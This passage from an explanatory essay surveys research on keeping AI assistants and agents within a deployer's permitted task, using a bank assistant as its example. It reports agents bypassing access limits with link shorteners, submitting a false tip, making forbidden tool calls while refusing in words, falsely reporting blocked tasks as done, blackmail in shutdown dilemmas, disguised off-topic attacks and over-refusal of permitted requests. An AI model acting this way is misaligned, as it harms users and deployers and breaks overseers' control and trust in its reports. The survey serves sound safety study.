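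Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Steering to Say No*, 2026) applied steering to models that handle images and text. They found the refusal direction by adding the start of a refusal, such as "Sorry," to off-purpose questions and measuring how the activations changed. They then trained a small additional network to make similar changes for off-purpose questions but not for permitted ones.

Each experiment permitted questions on one school or university subject and used 200 permitted and 200 off-purpose questions for training. With physics permitted, one LLaVA model refused 99.5 percent of off-purpose questions after steering, 9 percent after fine-tuning, and none with a prompt alone. It didn't refuse any physics questions with any method. Steering produced more refusals of off-purpose questions than fine-tuning in 41 of 48 comparisons. So a small number of examples isn't always enough for fine-tuning,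 although 128 could be enough in the experiments by Yunis and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues don't appear to have kept whole kinds of off-purpose question out of training, so their results provide little evidence about transfer to unseen kinds. But they did show how easily refusal spreads to permitted questions. Their training penalized the squared cosine between the average change for permitted questions and the average change for off-purpose ones, which pushes the two changes toward right angles. Without this penalty, one model refused 80.5 to 100 percent of permitted questions, depending on the subject, compared with 0 to 9.5 percent with it. Its refusals of off-purpose questions hardly changed, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

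### Training for many boundaries at once

So far, each model has had one permitted task. A developer can also train a model on many tasks, each with a written description, hoping it learns to compare any request with any description. A bank could then use the model without collecting its own negative examples.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, made an early attempt at this. They had language models write 1,080 conversations in nine areas, including health, insurance and travel. Each conversation followed detailed instructions for an assistant and came with five distractors, messages meant to lead it off topic. They trained a model with 43 billion parameters to decline the distractors, but held back all the banking conversations for the test.

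Before this training, the model declined 23 percent of the distractors in the banking conversations. Afterwards it declined 99 percent of them and wrongly refused 0.2 percent of other messages. What it learned about staying on topic apparently carried over to an area it hadn't trained on.

The same model declined only 75 percent of the new distractors that two experts wrote for 20 of the banking conversations. A version trained on conversations from a different language model, Mixtral, declined 95 percent, but it also wrongly refused 3.3 percent of permitted messages, compared with 0.5 percent for the first version. Some of its advantage may have come from being more likely to refuse any message.

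The experts' distractors were more subtle. In a conversation about booking a flight to Miami, asking for a book recommendation changes the subject abruptly, while asking about Miami's best beaches sounds like a natural next step. On average, the experts' distractors were closer in meaning to the preceding message than the synthetic ones. This also fits the prediction that near off-purpose requests are harder to refuse than far ones. But the comparison is imperfect because nearly a quarter of the experts' distractors mainly broke rules about tone or style, and some of those may not have been off-purpose.

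Chua and colleagues trained separate classifiers to compare a user's request with a system prompt. One read the two texts together, while another turned each into an embedding before comparing them. On new synthetic data, the first caught 99 percent of off-topic requests and the second caught 95 percent. About 99 percent of the requests they flagged were off-topic. Both also did well on test data written by other language models.

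The order reversed on three collections of harmful requests, which the researchers paired with random system prompts and treated as off-topic. The classifier that read the system prompt and request together caught 74 to 83 percent, and the one that embedded them separately caught 86 to 99 percent. A bank choosing between them on synthetic data alone would have picked the one that did worse on these requests.

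Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used these off-topic classifiers internally since September 2024. Chua and colleagues recommend labeling a sample of real requests after launch and retraining on them. None of the experiments in this section used a log of unsorted requests for training, so they don't test the prediction that such a log helps only with the kinds of off-purpose request it contains.

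*Fence* provides a rare test on real requests, from a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about managing cash. It trained a small Gemma model on 250 real permitted questions and 250 synthetic off-topic ones, then tested it on 154 permitted and 46 off-topic questions, all real and labeled by people. The model classified 76 percent of the test questions correctly, slightly below the 77 percent that a filter would get by accepting everything.

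The trained filter did catch some off-topic questions, although its accuracy alone makes it look useless. *Fence* also reports a macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to performance on permitted and off-topic questions. The filter scored 0.66, while accepting everything would score about 0.44. The accuracy and F1 score imply that the filter caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic questions and wrongly refused about 24 of the 154 permitted ones.

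That is far below the 95 to 99 percent that Chua and colleagues' classifiers caught on synthetic requests. The test was small, and *Fence* used much less training data, so the use of real requests may not fully explain the gap. Still, the bank would be wise to test its filter on real off-purpose requests before relying on a high score from synthetic ones.

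## Can a written statement of purpose replace negative examples?

The bank can also tell the model in words what its assistant is for. For example, it might write, "Help customers with cards and loans, but don't advise them on investments." The model can then tell that loans are part of the assistant's job and investment advice is not, which it could not learn from a file of card questions.

A written description can supply the assumptions that positive examples lack because the model learned the relevant concepts in pre-training. Its training data included a great deal of text about money, so it can apply the word "investments" to shares, bonds and funds without an example of any of them. Similarly, in the number game, a player who is told "powers of two" doesn't have to guess the rule from 2, 4 and 16.

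A description can still fail in two ways. The model may apply a phrase such as "financial advice" differently from how the bank meant it, as with the question about which savings account to choose. The model may also correctly identify a request as outside the limit and answer it anyway. In the scoping experiments by Yunis and colleagues, small models with only a system prompt refused 28 to 42 percent of the off-purpose requests that the trained models had never seen.

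### Twenty-one written purposes

OffTopicEval (Lei et al., ICLR 2026) is the largest test of written boundaries. Its 26 models, 20 open-weight and six closed, each received the written instructions for each of 21 assistants. Each assistant was tested on 50 in-scope questions written by ChatGPT, the 3,351 exam questions, and a disguised version of every exam question, reworded to look like part of the assistant's task while asking for the same information.

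These are some of the results in English.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-purpose questions refused | Disguised off-purpose questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
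| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

For the best models of 2025, a written statement was enough to stop nearly all these questions without any negative examples. Newer models have since come out, so the table is a poor guide to what a bank could buy now, but it shows how differently models can respond to the same instructions.

Most models did worse on disguised questions, which fits the prediction from open-set recognition that near requests are harder to reject than far ones. However, these questions are near only in wording, since a disguised question about virology is still about virology. OffTopicEval provides little evidence about requests that are near in subject, as the question about which shares to buy is to banking.

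Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern. It answered 92 percent of the plain exam questions and refused most of the disguised ones, perhaps because they looked like attempts at manipulation. A model can therefore score well on disguised questions without learning the boundary.

The labels may also contain a few mistakes. A small language model checked each exam question against the instructions of one randomly chosen assistant, but all 21 assistants received it, so some questions could be in scope for one of the other 20. The in-scope questions were also multiple-choice, a format people rarely use when writing to their bank.

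Even the high scores don't guarantee that a model will keep to its task. Lei and colleagues found another disguise, which they don't disclose, that got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a coding question outside their instructions. Disguises also made answers less accurate. Llama-3.3's accuracy on exam questions fell from 83.5 to 71.3 percent when the questions were disguised as BankHelper requests. A bank's assistant that answers a disguised question may therefore also answer it wrongly.

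### Which part of the statement works?

Lei and colleagues also built up the instructions for five models, adding one part at a time. The eight parts of the BankHelper instructions introduce the assistant, describe its role, list what it may do, list what it must not do, tell it to resist attempts to get around its rules, supply a sentence for refusing, give examples, and sum up. This table shows how often three of the models refused plain off-purpose questions as the instructions grew.

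| Instructions up to and including | Llama-3.3 70B | Phi-4 | Qwen-3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 18% | 44% | 30% |
| Allowed behavior | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Forbidden behavior | 33% | 54% | 44% |
| Resisting attempts to get around the rules | 73% | 77% | 65% |
| Sentence for refusing | 85% | 87% | 75% |
| Everything | 71% | 84% | 82% |

Describing the job had little effect, and listing forbidden subjects helped only moderately. The largest increase came from the part about resisting misuse. For BankHelper, this part is an instruction to discard off-topic requests and stay strictly within its scope. It adds almost no information about where the boundary is, so these models seem to have benefited more from firmer orders to refuse than from a clearer description of the task. However, the parts always came in the same order, so some of the effect could be due to length or position.

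Adding the examples made four of the five models slightly less likely to refuse questions, whether plain or disguised. Three of BankHelper's four examples show the assistant answering a question, so they do little to show what it should refuse. A bank that adds examples to its statement should probably include more refusals, especially of requests close to the boundary.

Longer instructions also caused more false refusals. Mistral 24B accepted 91 percent of in-scope questions when given only the introduction and 72 percent when given all eight parts, while its refusals of disguised questions rose from 7 to 77 percent.

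### The same statement in other conditions

Several models refused more disguised questions in Chinese and Hindi than in English, although models might be expected to follow a boundary less well in languages they know less well. Qwen-3 235B refused 29 percent in English, 40 percent in Chinese and 62 percent in Hindi. The disguises were translated from English and may have lost some of their effect. Some models also became more reluctant to answer in general. Mistral 24B refused 97 percent of disguised questions in Hindi, but it accepted only 49 percent of in-scope ones, compared with 73 percent in English. A bank that measured only refusals of disguised questions would miss that it was turning away about half of its customers who write in Hindi.

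Letting models write out their reasoning before they answer had mixed effects. It might help them compare a request with their instructions, but when Lei and colleagues turned it on in five Qwen-3 models, all five refused fewer plain off-purpose questions. The 32-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 97 to 38 percent. Lei and colleagues suspect that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify accepting a request.

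But two other sizes of Qwen-3, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, improved with reasoning. The larger one's refusal rate on disguised questions rose from 24 to 93 percent, while its acceptance rate on in-scope questions fell from 85 to 82 percent. These two sizes have a separately trained reasoning version, while the other five use one model for both modes. How developers train a model to reason may therefore matter more than whether it reasons.

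A model that mistakenly answers one off-purpose question can also become less likely to refuse the next. Lei and colleagues gave a human resources assistant a disguised off-purpose question that they knew the model would answer, then asked another off-purpose question. Llama-3.3's refusals of plain questions fell from 99.6 to 53 percent, and its refusals of disguised ones fell from 69 to 3 percent. Mistral 24B still refused 99 percent of plain questions, but its refusals of disguised ones fell from 93 to 29 percent.

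The model may be treating its own earlier answer as an example of what the assistant does. If so, the conversation contains a positive example that contradicts the written statement, and the model often follows the example instead. A filter that checks each message separately wouldn't have this weakness, but it would miss requests that make sense only in context.

Llama-3.3 refused 69 percent of disguised questions when acting as the human resources assistant, but only 4 percent on average across all 21 assistants. A bank therefore can't assume a model that keeps to one written purpose will keep to another.

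### Reminding the model of its purpose

Lei and colleagues tried to improve refusals by adding a reminder after each question. In one version, they told the model to go back to its system prompt and decide whether to answer. In the other, they told it to restate the question in its shortest form and then decide.

| Model | Reminder | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-purpose questions refused | Disguised off-purpose questions refused |
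|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | None | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| | Go back to the prompt | 98.3% | 98.4% | 85.4% |
| | Restate the question | 91.4% | 96.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | None | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| | Go back to the prompt | 37.1% | 97.4% | 69.3% |
| | Restate the question | 92.7% | 63.8% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| | Go back to the prompt | 98.2% | 99.3% | 73.4% |
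| | Restate the question | 98.4% | 98.9% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| | Go back to the prompt | 56.6% | 100% | 93.8% |
| | Restate the question | 81.9% | 100% | 70.6% |

Llama-3.3's results are the most informative. The reminder contains no information about any assistant's task, but it raised refusals of disguised questions from 4 to 85 percent, and the model still accepted 98 percent of in-scope ones. The model must already have been able to work out most of the boundary from the written statement but not applied it. Negative examples might have fixed the same fault, but not by supplying missing knowledge.

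Both reminders also require the model to begin its reply with an explicit yes or no, so some of the improvement may come from making the model decide before it starts to answer.

For other models, the reminder to go back to the prompt mostly increased refusals of all requests. Suppose the bank uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and gets 10,000 requests, of which 200 are off-purpose and undisguised. At the rates in the table, the reminder would stop about two more off-purpose requests and turn away about 3,900 more permitted ones. With Llama-3.3, it would stop 57 more off-purpose requests and turn away 130 more permitted ones. The effect also depends on the language. With the reminder, Mistral 24B's acceptance of permitted questions rose slightly in English but fell from 67 to 19 percent in Hindi.

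Lei and colleagues also used the statement to find a steering direction. They wrote a reversed version of an assistant's instructions, which told the model to reject permitted questions and accept all others. They then ran 15 permitted questions under both versions and used the differences in the model's activations as the direction. Finding the direction took no negative examples, but choosing the best layer and strength did. For BankHelper, steering raised the overall scores of three models by 3 to 17 points.

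Training on sorted examples was less successful. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 questions, half in scope and half off-purpose, from ten assistants with different instructions. Afterward, Gemma-3 27B refused 54 percent of plain off-purpose questions, down from 94 percent, and Qwen-3 4B refused 3 percent, down from 60 percent. The training answers to in-scope questions came from the same models running without instructions, so training may have taught them to answer as if they had no instructions. Sreedhar and colleagues, who had more success, trained on conversations that followed detailed instructions throughout.

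### Do reasons generalize better than cases?

The examples in that experiment paired each off-purpose question with a stock refusal. A trainer could instead explain in each reply why the request is off-purpose, hoping the model would apply the reason to new kinds of requests.

There is good evidence that something like this works for ethical conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can pursue its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The main model studied, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests.

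The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the test, in all of which the assistant behaves well. Misbehavior fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new replies to such scenarios by adding instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training. These replies tended to explain the ethical reasons for the choice, and training on them reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent.

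In another set of examples, less like the tests, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of this advice as from about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the replies. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, misbehavior was 19 percent.

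Describing the desired character also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, and its rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65 to 19 percent. Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material written as questions and answers. A bank might likewise get better results by training its assistant on documents about the assistant than on a list of questions about the rules, though nobody seems to have tried this for a permitted task.

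Seven months later, a colleague at Anthropic was less hopeful about such training. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training methods transfer much better than others on particular tests, and the better methods can still fail in many situations that nobody tested. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that they can't rule out harmful behavior that their tests miss.

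Both accounts concern ethical conduct, not the limits of a permitted task. Training on reasons may work by connecting the model's behavior to what it learned about blackmail and honesty in pre-training. Pre-training gives it no similar information about what one particular bank wants.

Reasons should therefore help with the parts of a boundary that follow from them. If the bank explains that it has no license to give investment advice, a model could work out that it should also decline to recommend a pension fund, even if no example mentions pensions. But if the bank leaves travel insurance to another department for historical reasons, the model could not infer this from any principle, so the bank would have to state the exception or give an example.

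A fairly simple, direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same off-purpose requests, one with bare refusals and the other with refusals that give the deployer's reasons, and compare them on kinds of request that neither had seen. Until someone does this, the case for training on reasons in scoping rests on analogy.

### Requests that the statement never mentions

Suppose BankHelper has just explained how to freeze a lost card, and the customer asks for the same instructions in Polish. Its instructions don't mention translation. Almost any bank would want the assistant to help, but a model that refused everything unlisted would decline.

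OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to consider what a deployer evidently intends. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of those from whoever has more authority, which puts the bank ahead of its customers. Anthropic's constitution similarly says that if a deployer's instructions don't cover a case, Claude should lean toward helping within their spirit.

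The best argument for this approach is that nobody can write a complete list of permitted requests. A strict assistant refuses whatever the bank forgot to mention, which will probably include many ordinary requests that seemed too obvious to write down. The bank is also paying for a model that can understand its purpose, and a strict rule wastes much of that ability.

However, the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces that person's judgment with its own (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The passage is mainly about users, but OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions. A model would make this mistake if it decided that the bank would secretly welcome investment advice.

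Lei and colleagues take a much stricter view, arguing that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has "fundamentally lost control" and that this may be a sign of more dangerous failures. If a model can't follow a plain instruction to ignore exam questions, a bank has little reason to trust it with subtler rules about customers' money. They also mention Air Canada, which had to honor what its chatbot told a customer. But that chatbot gave wrong information about the airline's own fares, a subject within its task, so a stricter boundary wouldn't have prevented the error.

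A better argument for strictness is that a bank can audit it. Staff can compare a refused request with a list, but they can't easily check a model's guess about what the bank would have wanted. That guess may also change when the supplier updates the model, and users control much of the information it depends on. The results on disguised questions show how easily some models accept requests that only look permitted.

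Even a strict approach requires judgment. If BankHelper may answer "general banking FAQs", someone has to decide whether a question about a dead relative's account is one of them. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when the answer is uncertain, and the right choice depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the bank would want a request served, and suppose that a false acceptance costs c times as much as a false refusal. Refusing then has an expected cost of p, and serving has an expected cost of c(1 − p). Serving is better when

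p > c / (1 + c)

If wrongly accepting a request is as bad as wrongly refusing one, the assistant should serve any request that the bank would more likely than not approve. If wrongly accepting is 99 times as bad, the assistant needs to be 99 percent sure that the bank would approve. Translating instructions for freezing a card easily passes the first test and may pass the second. Recommending a pension fund could break the law, so the stricter test suits it better. A single policy for all unlisted requests would get one of these two cases wrong.

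The bank can settle much of this by stating what the assistant should do when unsure. The bank instructs BankHelper to refuse anything outside its scope, so a model that follows the bank's evident intent should be strict about other subjects too. The bank could add that the assistant may always translate or simplify a permitted answer but may not give anything resembling financial advice.

Examples still help explain such a statement if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. BankHelper's examples have the same weakness. For instance, none concerns a choice between savings accounts, where the model most needs help. Deployed models also may not fully follow published guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026)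 reports that OpenAI acknowledges its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

A bank's assistant can ask a customer whether "a better rate" refers to a loan, but only the bank can decide whether loans are in scope. If the assistant doesn't know what the bank permits, it could decline politely, refer the customer to staff and save the question for the bank to review. The bank would then have a real request from near its boundary, which it could use as a labeled example or address by adding a sentence to the statement.

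## Does a boundary learned for answers also govern actions?

Suppose the bank gives its assistant tools for looking up payments, freezing cards, ordering replacements and changing addresses. The assistant is now an agent, a language model that acts through other programs over several steps. A customer asks to replace a lost card, which is in scope. The assistant freezes the card, replaces the address on file, which looks old, with one from a past payment, and sends the new card to that address, where a stranger lives.

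A filter on requests wouldn't have prevented this, because the request was fine and only a later step fell outside the permitted task. The boundary now has to cover sequences of steps, because whether one step is permitted can depend on the steps before it. Ten tools allow a million sequences of six calls, without counting what the assistant enters in each call. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leaving the permitted task, a run of 20 steps has about an 18 percent chance of leaving it at least once.

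Demonstrations of successful work don't help much in learning which actions are forbidden. A recording of a clerk replacing a card shows which records the clerk changed, but not which ones the clerk knew to leave alone. If the clerk didn't change the customer's address, the recording doesn't show whether changing it was allowed. An agent that took only the steps in the recordings would get stuck whenever a customer's case was slightly different.

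Mistaken actions can also be harder to undo than mistaken answers. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) point out in *Mind the GAP* that people can filter or ignore harmful text, while a tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether models that refuse a request in words also refrain from acting on it. They set up simulated assistants in six fields: drug safety, finance, school administration, human resources, law and computer infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five tools that gave access to made-up sensitive data. In seven scenarios per field, a user tried to get restricted data, for example by claiming to be a senior official, inventing an emergency or just asking. Two more scenarios per field involved legitimate requests.

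Six models went through these scenarios with three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool, and one encouraged it to call tools freely. The main measure was the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call. The table covers only the attempts to get restricted data.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Cautious prompt | Prompt encouraging tool use | Neutral prompt, only runs with a tool call |
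|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 11% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks much safer than the others, but it called no tools in 74 percent of its runs with the neutral prompt. When it did call a tool, it made a forbidden call about three times in four. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that its lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. This seems a little harsh, because calling no tool is often the right response to a request for restricted data. Avoidance more clearly explains why DeepSeek, oddly, improved when the prompt encouraged tool use, since it then made about half as many calls.

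Performance also varied by field. With the neutral prompt, every model did best in human resources and law, where the six averaged 56 and 54 percent. They averaged 33 percent in finance and 20 percent in school administration.

In some runs the model attempted a forbidden call and then refused the request in its final reply. This happened in 219 runs with the cautious prompt, about 5 percent of the total, and nearly half of them were in law. GPT-5.2 had the widest mismatch. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, 79 percent of its refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7 percent for Claude.

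Not all of these runs are contradictory. The refusal comes after the tool calls, so a model may have fetched the data, recognized that it was sensitive and withheld it. That would still be a breach, because the query had already gone through, but the refusal would have kept the data out of the reply. It is harder to explain in this way why GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of personal details in its replies while putting the real details into its tool calls.

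Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models generate text and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. Nobody has confirmed this by examining the models' activations, but refusal is plausibly in part a learned form of text. A model fine-tuned to write "I cannot answer that" learns to produce a sentence, which doesn't stop a tool call that came before it. The four-billion-parameter model that produced text denying it had tools, just after receiving them, had also learned the wording of a refusal without the conditions that make it true.

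The separation can't be complete, though, because the cautious prompt raised the rate of safe runs by 15 to 42 points in all six models. Written instructions therefore affect actions, but not reliably.

Most of these scenarios involved manipulation, and all concerned restricted data, so they are only indirect evidence about off-purpose requests. The legitimate requests are closer to the bank's problem. The models made forbidden calls in 3.8 percent of those runs, ranging from none for Claude to 14.2 percent for DeepSeek. In one run, DeepSeek read the one logging setting it had to check, then requested the entire configuration, which included secrets.

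### Judging a run by what it changed

Coding agents are easier to judge by their actions because the effects stay in the project's files. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in isolated copies of software projects, with code, settings and a change history. After each run, fixed rules checked the agent's commands and its changes to files, data and permissions. A language model then looked for harm that the rules had missed, such as steps that were harmless individually but harmful together. This model could add violations but could not remove any that the rules had found.

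The user's request was reasonable in every task, and the danger came from one of three places:

- In 289 tasks, a project file or a tool's output contained hidden malicious instructions.
- In 186 tasks, there were no malicious instructions, but the agent could choose a risky shortcut instead of a safe method.
- In 241 tasks, something in the project, such as a comment or a settings file, indicated that the obvious approach was unsafe. Resetting a database, for instance, is routine on a developer's copy and disastrous on the live one.

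Excluding runs in which the agent failed harmlessly or refused without good reason, Claude Opus 4.6 did best but still caused harm in 54.7 percent. GPT-5.4 caused harm in 63.9 percent, and most of the open-weight models in 70 to 80 percent. Across all its runs, Opus 4.6 completed the task safely in 31 percent, refused with good reason in 8 percent and caused harm in 47 percent. Every task contained a trap, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in ordinary work.

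The same models are very good at refusing openly harmful requests. On HarmBench, Opus 4.6 complied with 0.6 percent and GPT-5.4 with none. But training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to choose a safe way of carrying out a legitimate one. Refusing wouldn't have solved the tasks with a risky shortcut, because the user wanted something legitimate and the agent only had to avoid the shortcut. One agent, for example, had to free disk space, and could either move some files or delete a cache that other people were using. Across all models, 68.3 percent of runs on these tasks were harmful, almost as many as the 70.1 percent on tasks with hidden malicious instructions.

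The tasks with warnings had the highest rate of harm, at 82.5 percent. This is discouraging for a bank that hopes to set limits in writing, although some agents may never have opened the file with the warning. Recognizing a danger did not always prevent harm. In 9 percent of its harmful runs, Opus 4.6 stopped only after the damage was done.

Greater ability can make this worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 got stuck or refused needlessly about half as often as the older DeepSeek-V3, but about 69 percent of its runs were harmful, up from about 54 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute nearly half of all harmful runs to misunderstanding the task and about a quarter to following malicious instructions. So misjudging what the task allowed was a more common cause of harm than obeying an attacker.

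### A form on a real website

Similar things have happened outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it shouldn't have on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Filling in a form fits that assignment, and a tip form presumably accepts messages from anyone, so the model would have had to work out for itself that it shouldn't fill in this one.

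In other cases Claude got around explicit restrictions. It found other ways to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than some earlier incidents during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic found in its September assessment that the models in those earlier incidents never stopped working on their assigned exercises. Their actions were still misaligned, meaning they went against what the company wanted. Checking whether the agent was still pursuing its assigned task would not have detected the problem. Similarly, a bank's assistant could do something the bank would never allow while helping a customer with a lost card.

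*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the website cases by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Without that access, the model can't submit a real form during an evaluation, whatever it has learned about forms.

### Listing what is allowed

A bank can set narrower restrictions of the same kind with permissions, which are rules about which tools the assistant may call and with what inputs. A program outside the model enforces them. For example, the assistant may freeze a card only if it belongs to the logged-in customer. The program blocks any call that isn't on a list of permitted calls, so the bank needs no negative examples. The bank can't list every acceptable sentence, but it can realistically list acceptable calls because a tool has a name and a few defined inputs. Disguising the request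 or translating it into Hindi doesn't get around the rule, because the card still belongs to the same customer.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested such rules in a third of their runs, using a program that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. With the neutral prompt, the program lowered the share of runs in which a model both made a forbidden call and revealed personal data. The share fell by 6 percentage points for Claude and by up to 31 for GLM.

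The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, and Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement had no detectable deterrent effect. But a model learned the rules only when the program blocked a call, and by then the attempt had already counted. The experiment was therefore a weak test of deterrence, and a model that knew the rules in advance might behave differently.

In preliminary observations, some models stopped when the program blocked a call, some tried to get the same result with other tools, and a few reported that they had finished the blocked task. For a bank, a false report could be worse than a refusal, because a customer might believe that a lost card was frozen when it wasn't.

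Permissions may also make a model less careful. In one run, Claude recognized that a user was trying to manipulate it and decided not to help, but then requested four stored passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether the user was entitled to them. The program blocked the requests in that run, but they would have gone through in the runs without enforcement.

### The same call for a different purpose

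A permission can depend on the call and on any facts the bank connects to it, such as who has logged in or whether a database is live. It can't depend on the purpose of the call if neither the call nor those facts reveal it. Suppose the assistant looks up customers' payments, 95 percent of the time to explain a disputed charge, which is permitted, and 5 percent of the time to work out how much a customer could put into shares, which isn't. The calls are identical, so even the best rule, which allows them all, is wrong 5 percent of the time. The same problem arises when customers ask "Can I get a better rate?" about both savings and loans.

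Tools that carry free text are the hardest to restrict. If the assistant may send messages to customers, it can send a poem or a share tip as well as instructions for a new card. A rule about who receives the message doesn't restrict what it contains, so the bank still has to learn a boundary between permitted and forbidden texts.

Calls that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. One call might show who lives at an address and another might show the payments from a joint account, and together they could reveal what a housemate spends. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their rules judge each call separately, and cite an experiment in which harmless calls combined into harmful sequences more than 90 percent of the time. A language model could review the whole sequence, but it would also rely on a learned boundary and make errors.

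The bank can reduce these problems by making its tools narrower. The agents that Hu and colleagues tested all had a general command line, so a single permitted tool could do almost anything to the project. If the bank's assistant could order a replacement card only to the address on file, it could never have sent one to a stranger. But it also couldn't help a customer who has just moved, so a stricter permission causes false refusals, just as a stricter threshold does.

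Blocked calls would also give the bank real examples of off-purpose steps from its own traffic, which it lacked at the start. Staff could remove cases where the rule was too strict and train the model on the rest. These examples would still omit any step that no rule can detect, such as looking up payments to give investment advice.
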